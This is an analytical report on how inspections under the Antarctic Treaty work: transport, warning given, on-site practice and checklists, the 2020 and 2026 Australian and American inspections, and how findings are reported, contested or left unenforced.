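France identified logistics, more than air fares, as the expensive part of an inspection. A state without its own ships or aircraft may be unable to organise one at all, and even a state that has them may struggle to spare suitable experts for long enough.

Most stations are on the coast, where resupply is easiest, so inspectors can reach them by ship. The American team of 2020 worked from the Coast Guard icebreaker Polar Star and finished in five days, according to HSToday's *U.S. Government Team Conducts Inspections in Antarctica*. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Research Vessels and Scientific Leadership in Antarctica* notes that a research ship can also carry inspectors.

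Inland stations usually require aircraft. Australia's 2010 team flew more than 12,000 kilometres. Between inspections, it stopped at Australia's own stations, including Mawson, which no director of the Division had visited for 13 years. Combining an inspection with other business spreads the cost, but makes stations near the inspecting state's own routes more likely to be inspected.

CSIS recommends that the United States inspect every three to five years and use American-operated transport. A team with its own ship or aircraft can also keep its destination secret.

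Observing a station from the air is cheaper than landing, but it may not show whether the station complies with the treaty. In 2010 Australian observers found Russia's Molodezhnaya station unoccupied and its ski-way unusable, so they made several low, slow passes and watched from the plane's open rear ramp. Snow covered much of the site, and they could draw few firm conclusions about compliance with the treaty or the Protocol. They gave their photographs to the Russian government. Australian observers returned in 2020 and inspected the station on the ground between 25 January and 2 February, according to the Australian Antarctic Division.

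The extra flights that Press and McGee recommend would help most at sites that no one has seen for years, where even a photograph of the buildings would provide new information.

Satellites can photograph the same place repeatedly without the host's help or knowledge. McCarthy and Jeong (2023) reported for CNN that commercial satellite images from early 2023 showed new support facilities and groundwork for a larger structure at China's fifth station, where work had paused for several years. American and Australian observers had visited the site in 2020, but only the images revealed that construction had resumed.

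In the 2017 answers, Australia recommended using satellite images to plan an inspection, and ASOC suggested comparing images taken over time. These comparisons can reveal a new antenna or fuel tank, which helps a team decide where to look first. They cannot show who uses the antenna or what data it receives, and ordinary satellite cameras cannot photograph the ground through cloud or during the polar night.

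Drones get closer than satellites and cost far less than a crewed aircraft, but someone has to bring them within range. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Drone use set to rise in Antarctica* describes the Division's first operational use of drones, in the summer of 2015–16, when a three-kilogram drone flown from a supply ship helped the ship through sea ice. An observer could use one in the same way to look over a station's roofs and outlying masts. COMNAP's *RPAS Handbook* (2023) covers operating drones in Antarctica, including flights beyond the pilot's line of sight.

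The right of aerial observation does not depend on the kind of aircraft, so it should extend to drones. However, the 2018 environmental guidelines of the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting restrict flights that disturb concentrations of birds and seals, and ASOC supported drones only where they were safe and did not interfere with work at the site. An unannounced drone could endanger a station's helicopters, so its operator would normally have to contact the station first.

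### How much warning to give

Most stations know beforehand that observers are coming, although the treaty does not require notice. Press and McGee attribute this to concern for the observers' safety. Australia said in 2017 that advance contact can ensure that the team arrives safely, that the visit does not clash with other work and that the station can lend vehicles if necessary. South Africa added that stations need time to have the right people and information ready. The United States and ASOC accepted that notice may be useful but insisted that governments keep the option of arriving unannounced.

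Even inspections that governments call unannounced are seldom a complete surprise. CSIS describes the American visit to China's new station in 2020 as a surprise inspection, although the team had notified all three stations on its route about 36 hours before it reached the first. The U.S. State Department (2012) published the dates of the joint U.S.-Russian inspection in January 2012 two days before it began.

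A long warning would do the most damage to an inspection, because with several weeks' notice a government could remove equipment on the next supply ship or postpone an awkward activity until the observers had left. It therefore matters that the United States kept its destinations from other governments in December 2019, and that each additional partner in a joint inspection makes a leak more likely.

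A day or two of notice weakens an inspection less than longer notice does, at least when the evidence is large. Station staff could hardly dismantle a radar in that time, and they could send it away only if a ship or aircraft happened to be there. They could, however, lock up papers, agree on what to say or switch an instrument to a different task. Some of this takes only minutes, and staff would have that much warning anyway from seeing a ship or plane approach.

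## At the station

Four Australian observers arrived at Jang Bogo, the South Korean station on the Ross Sea, on the morning of 5 January 2020. The station leader and his senior technical staff met them, gave a presentation and showed them round. By the afternoon the observers were inspecting China's facility on Inexpressible Island, about 35 kilometres to the south. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Australian Antarctic Treaty Inspections* (2020) describes these two visits and four others from the same season, and shows how observers spend their time on site.

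### From the briefing to the photographs

The station leader first briefs the observers on how many people are on site, what they are working on, how supplies arrive and which systems are not yet running. At Inexpressible Island, the Australians learned that 21 people were there: six scientists, five people doing research for the permanent station that China planned to build, and ten who ran the site. Observers can check such figures by counting beds and asking a scientist to explain an instrument. At Taishan, a Chinese summer camp about 520 kilometres inland, five of the 17 people were scientists, and the observers talked to them and looked at their equipment.

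A research station may have no scientists for innocent reasons. At Russia's Molodezhnaya station, Australian inspectors found a crew of seven with no scientists. The crew was running a skiway and stabilising or dismantling disused buildings at what had once been the largest Soviet station in Antarctica.

After the briefing, inspectors tour the station, usually with the station leader as guide. Jang Bogo has 16 buildings totalling 4,661 square metres. The Australians saw the operations room, laboratories, medical suite, kitchen, bedrooms and greenhouse in the main building, then the generators, garages, workshops and warehouses, and finally the fuel tanks, helicopter pads, tractor sleds and balloon launcher outside. The operations room was probably the most informative stop for checking compliance with Article I. Its staff handle the station's radio traffic, follow aircraft, track people by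 beacon and use 47 cameras to help watch for fires and other hazards.

All this took one morning. If the morning lasted four hours and the presentation took one, the observers had about 11 minutes per building on average. That is long enough to recognise a generator hall or a half-empty store, but hardly long enough to open crates or find out where an instrument sends its data. A team can spend longer in each building by splitting up, but then fewer people, with a narrower range of skills, inspect each room.

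Stores deserve attention because any equipment not yet in use would be there. At Inexpressible Island, the observers examined the containers housing generators, fuel and water equipment. They also noted storage containers with construction equipment, waste and general materials, but their report gives no inventory of the contents.

A visit is especially useful for checking what satellite images can't show. Taishan has a building under the snow, about 30 metres from the main one. The station leader said Chinese crews had finished it in the 2018–19 season. A satellite image would show little more than its entrance, exhausts and air intake. The Australian inspectors walked along its central corridor and found generators, batteries, electrical inverters and water treatment equipment, but snow hid the fuel tanks and some of the pipes even from them.

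Observers ask questions throughout the tour, and the Australians reported getting answers to all their questions at every occupied station. The quality of the conversation varied. At Molodezhnaya the two sides communicated through translation software, which is adequate for asking how much fuel a tank holds but makes it hard to have a technical discussion or notice that someone is avoiding a subject.

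The observers also compared what they saw with what the operating government had declared. At Jang Bogo, they used the environmental evaluation that South Korea had circulated before building the station, and concluded that the buildings and their operation followed it closely. This comparison also helps with Article I. The evaluation describes the planned buildings and their uses, so an extra building or mast would stand out. But the comparison does not make up for a missing notice of military personnel and equipment, because a soldier can work in a building that matches the plans.

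Photographs preserve evidence for the next inspection team. The Australian report includes pictures of laboratories, fuel tanks, telescopes and antennas. At Gondwana, a German summer station, the observers compared the site with their country's 2011 inspection and noticed that an outdoor toilet and two water pipelines were gone. The same kind of comparison would show any antenna added since the earlier inspection.

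The report also separates what the observers saw from what staff told them, as the preamble to the inspection checklists recommends, though the distinction is easy to miss. For example, the Australian chapter on Jang Bogo includes the statement that "no military personnel are used in support of the station's activities", but it appears in a paragraph on what the station's staff told the observers.

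Most visits last between half a day and a day. In 2006 the U.S. State Department reported on a 20-day inspection, including travel, that covered six stations and three tour ships. In 2020 an American team covered three stations and two other sites in five days. The Australians spent nine days at Molodezhnaya, partly because bad weather grounded their plane. Inspection reports can be short. The British, Italian and South Korean foreign ministries' *Report of a Joint Inspection under Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty* (1993) gives most of the permanent stations four or five pages each.

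### What is on the checklist

In 1995 the Consultative Parties adopted four inspection checklists: one each for permanent stations, ships, abandoned stations and waste disposal sites. The resolution, reprinted in *Inspections under Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty*, states that observers should not use them as a questionnaire. The station checklist has 21 headings and 111 numbered items, which fall into these groups:

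| Subject | Items |
|---|---|
| Environment: impact assessment, wildlife, waste, protected areas | 33 |
| Logistics: transport, communications, fuel, water, power | 23 |
| General information, details of the inspection, personnel | 19 |
| Buildings, landing places and other structures | 11 |
| Safety: medical facilities, hazardous chemicals, emergencies | 9 |
| Firearms, explosives and military support | 5 |
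| Tourists and other private visitors | 5 |
| Scientific research | 4 |
| Knowledge of the treaty and its documents | 2 |

Only two items mention the military, compared with 15 on waste management. The two are "Describe any military support to the station" and "Details of military equipment held at station". Three more cover firearms and explosives, including their number or amount, purpose and storage.

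The list is somewhat more useful for checking Article I than the count suggests. Observers are also supposed to record "major aerial systems" (antennas), communications equipment, new construction, aircraft and the ministries responsible for the station, any of which could point to military activity. But the 1995 list has no item on who receives the data a station collects, which can matter more than the equipment itself in the case of an antenna or a telescope.

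Environmental items are also easier to judge than military ones. Many correspond to a definite rule, such as the need for a permit to enter a protected area, so observers can compare the answer with the rule. The military items require only a description of the equipment, and observers must decide for themselves whether its use is peaceful.

The ship checklist has the same five items on weapons and military support. According to its introduction, observers need the captain's consent to inspect a ship that is away from its loading point or does not fly a treaty member's flag.

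The parties adopted a revised checklist in 2010. The station list now covers "Antarctic stations and subsidiary installations", so its title no longer limits it to permanent stations. In 2020, staff at Belarus's Mount Vechernyaya, then still a summer station, gave the Australians a completed copy.

The large share of environmental items reflects a change in the aims of inspection after the parties signed the Environmental Protocol in 1991. The introductory note to the 1995 checklists describes the treaty's original inspections as "a means of enforcing the demilitarization provisions". The Protocol was not yet in force in 1995, but the parties wanted observers to use the lists to assess how far states were already carrying it out.

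Governments' announcements changed too. When the United States and Russia prepared their joint inspection of January 2012, the U.S. State Department listed limits on environmental impacts first among the obligations the team would review. The order of topics in a press notice is weak evidence, but the space each topic gets in a report is stronger. In the Australian chapter on Jang Bogo, waste, water, energy and fuel each have their own subsection, while military use comes up only in one sentence of the summary and in the sentence on personnel.

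Checking for military activity has remained a purpose of inspections, and American officials have recently given it more prominence. An announcement of the February 2020 US inspection, carried by the American armed forces' media service, DVIDS, stressed the importance of complying with the treaty's "arms control provisions".

### The American inspection of February 2020

The American observers reached the same stretch of coast about a month after the Australians. They inspected five sites:

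- Jang Bogo station (South Korea);
- Mario Zucchelli station (Italy);
- the Chinese facility on Inexpressible Island, which later became Qinling station;
- the runway that Italy was building near Mario Zucchelli;
- Antarctic Specially Protected Area 161.

All the observers, both security officials and civilian experts, had read the stations' filings in the Electronic Information Exchange System and other public sources. Jang Bogo was their first stop. The stations received about 36 hours' notice, which CSIS calls a customary courtesy.

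The observers had access to all parts of the three stations and found no weapons, military equipment or explosives. There were military personnel at Mario Zucchelli and Jang Bogo, but this did not breach Article I, which allows them in Antarctica for peaceful purposes. The team reported that it had "found no violations of Treaty provisions reserving Antarctica solely for peaceful purposes".

The two stations with military personnel belonged to Italy and South Korea, both American allies, while the CSIS account mentions none at the Chinese facility. Anyone who treated soldiers as the main sign of a breach would have suspected the wrong stations. The account does not state whether Italy and South Korea had announced these personnel in advance, as Article VII requires.

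The finding at Jang Bogo also differs from what South Korean staff had told the Australians in January, that no military personnel supported the station's work. Both accounts may be true, since some military personnel could have arrived in the meantime, or the staff may have been thinking of military units rather than individuals on secondment. Still, the two teams visited the station within a few weeks of each other and got different answers on one of the few explicitly military items on the checklist. A team that wants a reliable answer has to ask about each person's employer and duties, and preferably see a staff list.

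Most of the American recommendations were about other subjects. The team worried most about the strain that an accident at one of the three stations would put on McMurdo, so it encouraged the Chinese station to communicate more with its Italian and South Korean neighbours. The Australians had also heard of little contact beyond a visit to Mario Zucchelli by the crew of the Chinese icebreaker and some exchanges with Jang Bogo about weather services.

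The Americans also "strongly encouraged" China to complete the environmental evaluation for its new station. China had circulated drafts in 2014 and 2018 but no final version, as the Australians had noted in January. It submitted one in October 2021. The inspection may have helped, though China needed to finish the document anyway before building a permanent station. The team also pointed to a "significant disparity" in how much information governments file and urged them to share at least as much as before.

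The CSIS account comes from the official who led the team, so he had some interest in presenting the inspection as thorough. But the Australians had independently visited two of the same three stations and also judged them consistent with peaceful use. Their agreement gives the result some support, although agreement from a country that was not an American ally would be stronger evidence.

An American inspection in 1980 followed much the same pattern. The observers travelled on the icebreaker Polar Sea. On 31 January they inspected two stations on King George Island, Poland's Arctowski and the Soviet Union's Bellingshausen, so even at the Soviet station they evidently spent less than a full day. They finished the next day at Argentina's Esperanza. They treated the visits as official but friendly, and found no evidence of violations.

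### Australia's six inspections in 2020

The Australian team consisted of the director of the Australian Antarctic Division, one of its policy advisers, a field leader and a lawyer from the foreign ministry. None of them came from a defence agency. Between 5 January and 2 February they inspected six facilities:

| Facility | Time on site | Access | Main environmental findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jang Bogo (South Korea) | a morning | all areas requested | high standards, no fuel leaks |
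| Inexpressible Island (China) | an afternoon | all areas requested | single-walled fuel tanks, rubber fuel hose lying on the ground |
| Gondwana (Germany) | a day or less | outside only | clean site |
| Taishan (China) | less than a day | all areas requested | unsuitable fuel pipes, no visible protection against spills |
| Molodezhnaya (Russia) | nine days | some buildings unsafe or locked | polluted ground, a burst fuel tank, decaying buildings |
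| Mount Vechernyaya (Belarus) | a day or less | all areas requested | filtered waste water released onto bare rock |

Before the visit, Germany had told Australia that Gondwana would be unoccupied and locked, so the observers examined the outside and looked through the windows. The treaty requires stations to be open to inspection at all times, but the Australians did not report the locked doors as a breach. Many summer stations are empty for whole seasons, so a team planning to inspect one should ask for a key or for someone to open it.

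The observers had plenty of time at Molodezhnaya, which no one had inspected on the ground since 1983. The site measures about four kilometres by three. They counted around 60 buildings and 15 fuel tanks, each of which they thought could hold more than a million litres. They also found radar buildings, large antenna arrays and a complex for launching and tracking research rockets.

A rocket launch site and antenna arrays could raise questions under Article I. The observers saw that most of the station was out of use and that several arrays were in ruins. The seven people on site used only about six buildings. The Australians judged the station and the activities they saw to be consistent with peaceful use, but they could not enter every building because meltwater surrounded some, others were close to collapse, and some buildings and rooms were locked.

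The environmental findings at Molodezhnaya were much more specific. A flood from a lake had burst one of the large tanks, leaving heavy oil sludge inside and fuel in the surrounding rock and sediment. The crew's own fuel store was in poor condition and had no barrier to contain a spill. Wind and water were scattering material from the damaged buildings. The observers recommended a full inventory of materials and contaminants as a first step, and thought a real clean-up would need far more people and money.

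During those nine days the Russian crew housed and fed the Australians and drove them to and from the skiway. Molodezhnaya still received the harshest assessment of the six, so hospitality evidently did not stop the observers from describing visible pollution. It might influence observers more when a station's military purpose is in doubt, because a critical finding would then amount to accusing their hosts of bad faith.

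The conclusions on military use were brief and almost identical. For five of the six facilities, the observers stated that what they saw was consistent with the treaty's obligations on "peaceful use and non-militarisation". For Gondwana, which they had seen only from outside, they said only that they had identified no breaches. The executive summary of the Australian Antarctic Division's report obscures this difference by stating that the team had full access everywhere, although the chapters on Gondwana and Molodezhnaya describe locked buildings. Judging a military finding therefore requires reading the chapter on the station as well as the summary.

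Taishan camp had an optical telescope for observing space, and its research included detecting debris in low Earth orbit. A telescope that can detect debris may also be able to track satellites. The observers listed the work under science and found the camp consistent with peaceful use, but they did not report what the telescope had been observing or who received the results.

### The American inspection of January 2026

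From 16 to 20 January 2026, American observers inspected five stations in East Antarctica: Davis and Law (Australia), Zhongshan (China), Bharati (India) and Progress (Russia). All but Davis are close together in the Larsemann Hills, as CSIS's *What Can the United States Do* notes, so the team could inspect them without long journeys.

Australian officials visited Zhongshan, Progress and Bharati on a single day in January 2020, between two of their inspections. They called these official visits, and their inspection report contains no findings on the three stations. Such a visit may well teach officials a lot, but it gives other governments no findings to read or challenge.

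The State Department announced the 2026 inspection on 22 January, after the team had finished. The notice, as Muntean quotes it, described the inspection as a sign of the government's commitment to ensuring compliance with the treaty system, "including provisions regarding prohibited military activities and mining". The quoted passages state the inspection's purpose but do not report what the observers found.

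According to China Decoded's *Pole to Pole*, a newsletter from the magazine Newsweek, the former White House national security official Alexander Gray said, without offering evidence, that the administration believed China was militarising some of its Antarctic bases and had undeclared military personnel there, probably along with staff of its Ministry of State Security.

Observers at Zhongshan could have tested part of this claim by asking for a staff list and questioning people about their work, but the result might still have been unclear. An army engineer out of uniform looks like any other engineer, and a station leader could hide one by giving him a civilian title. Even a confirmed soldier's presence, announced or not, would not by itself prove a breach of Article I.

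CSIS's *Governing Antarctica in 2026* (2026), written before the May consultative meeting in Hiroshima, predicted that the United States would present its findings there. According to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, the parties welcomed the American report. The minutes of the meeting came out by late June, possibly faster than ever before, according to *Antarctica’s ‘Ice Curtain’ actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released* (Walters, 2026). None of these accounts gives the observers' conclusion on military use, which has to come from the American inspection report itself. The parties' welcome doesn't show what the observers concluded, since governments can welcome a report whatever it contains.

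## Reporting a finding and acting on it

The American inspection ended on 20 January 2026, and the consultative meeting in Hiroshima considered the report in May. The Antarctic Treaty has no rules on the steps in between. It lets observers inspect, but does not require their government to write a report, show it to anyone or publish it. The rules on reports come from the Environmental Protocol.

### From the draft to publication

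Article 14 of the Protocol, reprinted in the Centre for International Law's *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991), requires these steps:

1. The report goes to every state whose stations, equipment, ships or aircraft it covers.
2. Those states get an opportunity to comment.
3. The report and any comments go to all parties to the Protocol and to the Committee for Environmental Protection, which advises the consultative meeting.
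4. The consultative meeting considers them.
5. The report becomes public.

The article sets no deadlines and gives the inspected state no power to block or rewrite the report. If that state disputes a finding, its comments circulate with the report, and the inspecting government decides whether to revise the report. Anyone judging a finding should also read the comments, because they may explain an instrument that the observers misunderstood.

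These duties bind every government that can send observers, because a state must join the Protocol before it can become a Consultative Party. But they apply only to inspections made to protect the environment and check compliance with the Protocol. For a finding about military use from an inspection under Article VII of the treaty, all five steps are only custom.

In practice the difference is seldom visible, because governments usually put both kinds of finding in one report and send it through the Article 14 procedure. Australia's 2020 report did this, with pages on fuel and waste and a sentence or two on peaceful use for each station. Still, a government could lawfully leave a military suspicion out of the public report and share it only with its allies, so a report that mentions no military activity does not prove that the observers suspected none.

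Inspections were item 14 on the agenda of the 2023 meeting. The Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty records that the parties assigned the item to the working group on operations, science and tourism, while a separate group handled policy and legal questions. This arrangement suits findings about fuel tanks, but a charge of military use would also raise legal questions, and the parties would probably want to discuss it elsewhere.

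### Whose finding it is

According to the Netherlands, the Republic of Korea and the United States, Argentina pointed out in 2017 that an inspector's recommendations reflect "only the opinion of a particular Party". The same is true of a finding that a station has broken the treaty. No inspectorate checks it and no court automatically rules on it. The treaty's secretariat could not do either. Its executive secretary, Albert Lluberas, described it as "a small administrative unit" in *The Ice Curtain* (2025), an investigation by the South African news organisation Daily Maverick.

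The consultative meeting could in theory declare a breach, but any decision needs unanimous approval, as The Nation (Thailand) noted during the Hiroshima meeting. If the accused state is a Consultative Party, it can block a finding against itself. A state without a vote would need one of the 29 Consultative Parties to block the finding on its behalf.

States readily use their veto on lesser matters. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, an "overwhelming majority" at Hiroshima wanted to make the emperor penguin a specially protected species, but the proposal failed. Requests from Canada, Belarus and Türkiye for Consultative status also failed to win consensus. Daily Maverick (2026) reported that China and Russia had blocked Canada, and Ukraine had blocked Belarus. A government accused of hiding weapons would therefore be very unlikely to give up its veto.

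The consensus rule does not stop a government from making an accusation at the meeting. In 2023 Finland's deputy foreign minister condemned the invasion of Ukraine in her opening speech. Russia objected that this was political, Ukraine answered, and many parties condemned Russia. China thought the meeting should discuss only Antarctic matters. The minutes record the four countries' positions by name, with no ruling on who was right. Adnkronos' *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord* (2026) reports that Ukraine said Russia was detaining a Ukrainian scientist and demanded the scientist's release, and that Russia disputed this. The host country's communiqué does not mention the exchange.

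A charge about weapons at a station would be harder to dismiss as irrelevant to Antarctica. But the meeting would most likely treat it the same way, by recording the accusation and the denial.

### If observers found a weapons store

If observers opened a container at a station and found anti-aircraft missiles, they could look at them, but the treaty gives them no power to seize the missiles or seal the container. Their government would depend on photographs, serial numbers, the exact location and a note of the station leader's explanation as evidence. It would also need a legal argument, because Article I does not list stored weapons among its examples. That argument would be fairly easy to make if the missiles had no plausible peaceful use, but the accused state could still contest it.

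The inspecting government could first raise the matter privately. The accused state might then remove the missiles without admitting anything, which could be the quickest way to end the breach. It might also deny everything and ship them out at the next resupply. If the matter stayed private, other governments would never learn of it, and the next inspection team would not know what to look for.

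The inspecting country can publish its evidence without anyone's consent. Other Consultative Parties can then send their own observers to the same station, and confirmation by a team from a country with no quarrel with the accused would make the finding much more convincing. However, the second team needs transport and has to arrive before the missiles are gone. If the first inspection took place in February, the second might have to wait until November.

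Article X commits every party to "appropriate efforts", consistent with the United Nations Charter, to prevent activities in Antarctica that go against the treaty. It gives governments a legal reason to protest, or to stop sharing flights and supplies with the offender. However, the article does not define "appropriate" or set up a procedure. Each government decides how much to do, so Article X achieves little if other governments doubt the evidence or do not want a quarrel.

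Under Article XI, states in a dispute must consult each other and try to settle it by negotiation, mediation, arbitration or other peaceful means of their choice. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2013), an American research centre, describes the International Court of Justice as the last resort under the article, but the Court can hear the case only if all parties to the dispute consent. If the accused state refuses consent, the only remaining duty is to keep looking for a peaceful settlement, and Article XI sets no time limit.

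The Protocol is stricter on some environmental disputes. Either side can take such a dispute to court or to an arbitral tribunal if, 12 months after a request for consultations, they have not agreed on how to settle it. States consent to this when they join the Protocol, which does not allow reservations.

| Subject of the dispute | Can the accused state prevent a ruling? |
|---|---|
| Weapons at a station (Article I of the treaty) | Yes, by refusing consent |
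| Observers turned away (Article VII of the treaty, Article 14 of the Protocol) | Yes, by refusing consent |
| Mining (Article 7 of the Protocol) | No |
| A missing environmental assessment (Article 8 of the Protocol) | No |
| Waste disposal (Annex III of the Protocol) | No |

A government could therefore obtain a binding ruling on how a station disposes of its waste, but not on missiles kept there. It might challenge the missiles indirectly if the accused state had constructed a building for them without the required environmental assessment. The tribunal could rule on the missing assessment, but it would have no jurisdiction over whether the building served a military purpose.

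Finally, the inspecting government could act outside the treaty, by imposing sanctions of its own or going to the United Nations Security Council. The Council's five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) are all Consultative Parties, and each can veto enforcement action, so the Council would be most useful against a smaller state that no permanent member protects. The government's own sanctions would need no Council vote, but they work only if the accused state depends on trade or cooperation with the states that impose them.

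None of these routes guarantees an official verdict against an unwilling state. Publication is the hardest route for the accused state to block, so the quality of the observers' evidence matters more than the choice of legal article.

### What becomes of ordinary recommendations

Most inspection reports advise on matters such as fuel pipes and waste water rather than make accusations. Argentina, Spain and the United States stressed in 2017 that such advice is not binding. The United States added that a station's operator has limited resources and may have good reasons to disagree with inspectors.

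The parties had already argued about this at their 2014 meeting in Brasília. Nine countries led by the United Kingdom presented common lessons from ten years of inspection reports. They proposed improvements such as installing fire alarms, managing waste better and sharing power, water and internet capacity between stations, and implied that inspected states should tell the meeting how they had corrected their problems. *Failing to learn from inspections* describes a long and fruitless discussion. Some parties objected that the recommendations would no longer be advisory if states had to report on them, and that compulsory reporting would infringe their sovereignty. The meeting agreed on little except that the secretariat should archive inspection reports so that users could search them by station.

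The best-documented response to a recommendation is China's final environmental evaluation for its fifth station, on the Ross Sea. China submitted it about 20 months after the American observers had urged it to, and more than a year before satellite images showed that construction had resumed. China might have finished the document without their urging.

The Australians also reported single-walled fuel tanks at the site, but it is harder to find out whether China followed the advice on equipment. Parties must report every year on how they are carrying out the Protocol, but no rule requires them to answer an inspection report point by point. Unless China volunteers the information, the next inspection team will have to check the tanks.

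Advice addressed to all governments is even easier to ignore. The 2020 American inspection team urged states not to reduce the information they exchange, but in 2026 the parties were still asking each other to improve their information exchange.

### Proposals for reform

In 2017, France and Britain suggested inviting inspected states to report on their follow-up two or three years after a visit. Australia, Spain and South Africa also favoured some way of tracking progress. ASOC, the alliance of environmental groups, argued that reports without follow-up would not strengthen the Protocol.

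Norway proposed treating breaches of the treaty differently from recommendations. A formal review might suit breaches, while a lighter procedure could cover recommendations, especially those that several inspections repeat. This would partly answer the objection about sovereignty, since states have already accepted the treaty's obligations. But someone would first have to decide that a breach had occurred, and the accused state would probably dispute that. The working paper ended with only a request that the meeting discuss how inspected parties "may wish to respond".

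A second proposal is for the consultative meeting to designate observers itself, which it has the power to do once it establishes procedures. A team it appointed would be harder to dismiss as the agent of a rival government. The meeting had not used this power as of 2017, and the Australian and American inspections since then have all been national.

Consensus is again the obstacle, because any Consultative Party could block the procedures, the choice of observers or the list of stations. Debating which stations to visit would also give those stations advance warning. In 2017, Britain and Norway insisted that taking part in inspections must remain each government's own choice. Because the power comes from the Protocol, some states might also argue that these observers should check only compliance with environmental rules.

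The Canterbury paper that counted 386 site visits recommended an independent inspectorate, a formal schedule and compulsory follow-up through the consultative meeting. Permanent inspectors could develop expertise in antennas and satellite equipment that a government assembling a team every few years may lack. They could also return to the same station, use the same method each time and compare the results. States would have to agree on who appoints and pays the inspectors and whether they may arrive unannounced. Claimant states opposed a permanent institution in 1959 because they feared it would weaken their claims, and some might do so again.

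Such an inspectorate would be most useful alongside national inspections. If it replaced them, a government that suspected a breach would lose its right to inspect without anyone's permission. Unless the parties also changed the consensus rule, a state accused of a breach could still stop the meeting from endorsing the inspectorate's report.

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a more modest plan that called for more joint inspections, a regular programme and a review of the checklists. It cited 11 on-site inspections in 2019–20 as evidence that states use the system regularly, which matches the six Australian and five American site visits that season. The gap of nearly four years that followed is a better argument for its plan. A published timetable would tell stations when to expect observers, but governments could avoid this by fixing the number of visits per season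 and keeping the destinations secret.

### Opening the meetings

Inspection reports eventually become public, but the parties discuss them in private. Rule 8 of the meeting's rules of procedure states that "the opening plenary session shall be held in public" and keeps other sessions private unless the meeting decides otherwise. Hosts have interpreted even the requirement for a public opening session narrowly. In Helsinki in 2023, the public part of the three-hour session lasted 25 minutes, after which the only journalist present was asked over a loudspeaker to leave.

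At the 2025 meeting in Milan, the Netherlands, Australia and South Korea proposed holding press briefings, giving non-governmental organisations wider access and publishing papers before meetings. They suggested a three-year trial and did not ask for every session to be public. Many parties feared that publicity would have unintended effects, and some thought the existing rules were open enough. Even ASOC saw some value in private sessions for frank discussion. According to Press and McGee, the meeting and its environmental committee both added transparency to their work plans.

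The case for privacy is stronger for inspections than for most other subjects. A government may find it easier to admit a problem at a station, or promise to remove some equipment, if no journalists are present. But privacy also lets a government obstruct a finding without defending itself in public.

Progress on openness was mixed at the 2026 meeting in Hiroshima. Japan planned two press conferences, and the chair spoke to reporters during and after the meeting. However, the organisers turned down Kobe University's application to observe part of the opening session, and Daily Maverick received no link to a public broadcast despite asking for months.

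The minutes of the Hiroshima meeting came out less than a month after it closed, according to Walters. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Shining a Light on Antarctic Governance* gives the normal wait as three to four months. Outsiders could therefore read the official account before the next inspection season began. They may still not learn who objected to what, because the minutes often attribute a position only to "some parties".

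## Why no military violation has been formally found

None of the inspections described so far led a government to report a military base, a weapons test or any other breach of Article I. States may have obeyed the ban, but the record would be the same if the ban covered very little, if observers missed serious breaches, or if governments did not report what they saw. Several of these explanations can be true at once, and how far an inspection result can be trusted depends on which ones are.

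### Suspicion, accusation and finding

An accused state can block any finding against it at the consultative meeting, so the absence of a formal finding is almost no evidence of compliance. The absence of accusations in national inspection reports is better evidence, because any of the 23 inspecting states could have published an accusation on its own.

Going by published accounts, no military violation has been formally found. Muntean's survey of the inspection system for CSIS mentions none, although he had been the State Department's senior adviser on Antarctica and would have had good reason to cite one. The White House's May 2024 *Fact Sheet* credited the treaty system with having "successfully maintained the peace" and cited 15 unannounced American inspections. The administration is unlikely to have written that if it knew one of those inspections had found a military breach.

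These are summaries, however, and observers have made several hundred site visits, so an old report could contain an accusation that later writers overlooked. Anyone who relies on a particular station's record should read the reports on that station in the secretariat's archive.

It is also unclear whether the American inspection of January 2026 found a breach. The communiqué Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued after the Hiroshima meeting mentions none, but it also omits Ukraine's dispute with Russia at the meeting, so the lack of any mention is weak evidence that no breach was found.

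Suspicions are much more common than findings. VOA (2024), the American government's international broadcaster, quotes a 2022 Pentagon report on China's dual-use technologies, facilities and research in Antarctica. The Pentagon judged that these were "likely intended, at least in part" to improve the capabilities of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. This is a judgement about intentions, and the quoted passage contains no allegation that China broke the treaty.

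The American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington think tank, alleges that PLA experts helped build a radar site at Zhongshan station that could interfere with American polar satellites. It also cites an influx of PLA personnel as one sign of Beijing's military objectives.

In January 2026, the former White House official Alexander Gray made the broadest recent accusation, that China had militarised bases with undeclared soldiers and intelligence staff. China Decoded notes that he offered no evidence. Undeclared soldiers would breach the duty to give advance notice of military personnel, but that duty would not obviously cover intelligence officers from a civilian ministry. "Militarising" a base could breach Article I, but the published account names no equipment or activity that an observer could look for.

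When Newsweek's correspondent later asked the State Department about further inspections, the department replied that it would use them to help verify that all parties "remain in full compliance". That wording seems inconsistent with a belief that China is already in breach, though it may just be diplomatic habit.

China denies wrongdoing. DeLaine Mayer reports in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that a Chinese embassy spokesperson called the country's activities "consistent with the stipulations of the Antarctic Treaty System". Xinhua's *China adopts law on Antarctic activities and environmental protection* (2026) repeats the commitment to peaceful use. The law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, includes a chapter on inspection and requires expedition permit applicants to submit activity plans. The permit files could help observers if China shared them, but a general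 assurance from Beijing is no better evidence than Gray's unsupported claim.

States have a much worse record of announcing their military personnel and equipment than of complying with Article I. Almost no government files this information, yet several openly send their armed forces to Antarctica, so some of the blank entries are almost certainly breaches. The parties can see these omissions but have not formally found any state in breach. The absence of a formal finding is therefore weak evidence that nobody has broken a rule.

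### Little to gain and some risk of exposure

The simplest explanation for the lack of formally found violations is that a military base in Antarctica would be expensive and of little use, since governments have better places to station missiles or train troops. In its 2025 analysis, CSIS argues that the treaty keeps the peace partly by "reducing the region's economic and military potential". Natural conditions also limit that potential. Builders must ship in all their materials and often need several years to finish a station, and the staff then depend on yearly deliveries of food and fuel.

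Satellite equipment is an exception. A satellite in polar orbit passes near both poles on every circuit while the Earth turns beneath it, so a station in the far south can contact it many more times a day than a station near the equator. *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent* (2026), from the Warsaw think tank OSW, names rivalry with the United States, "particularly in the space domain", as one reason for China's interest in Antarctica, and says Chinese research facilities play an important role in that rivalry.

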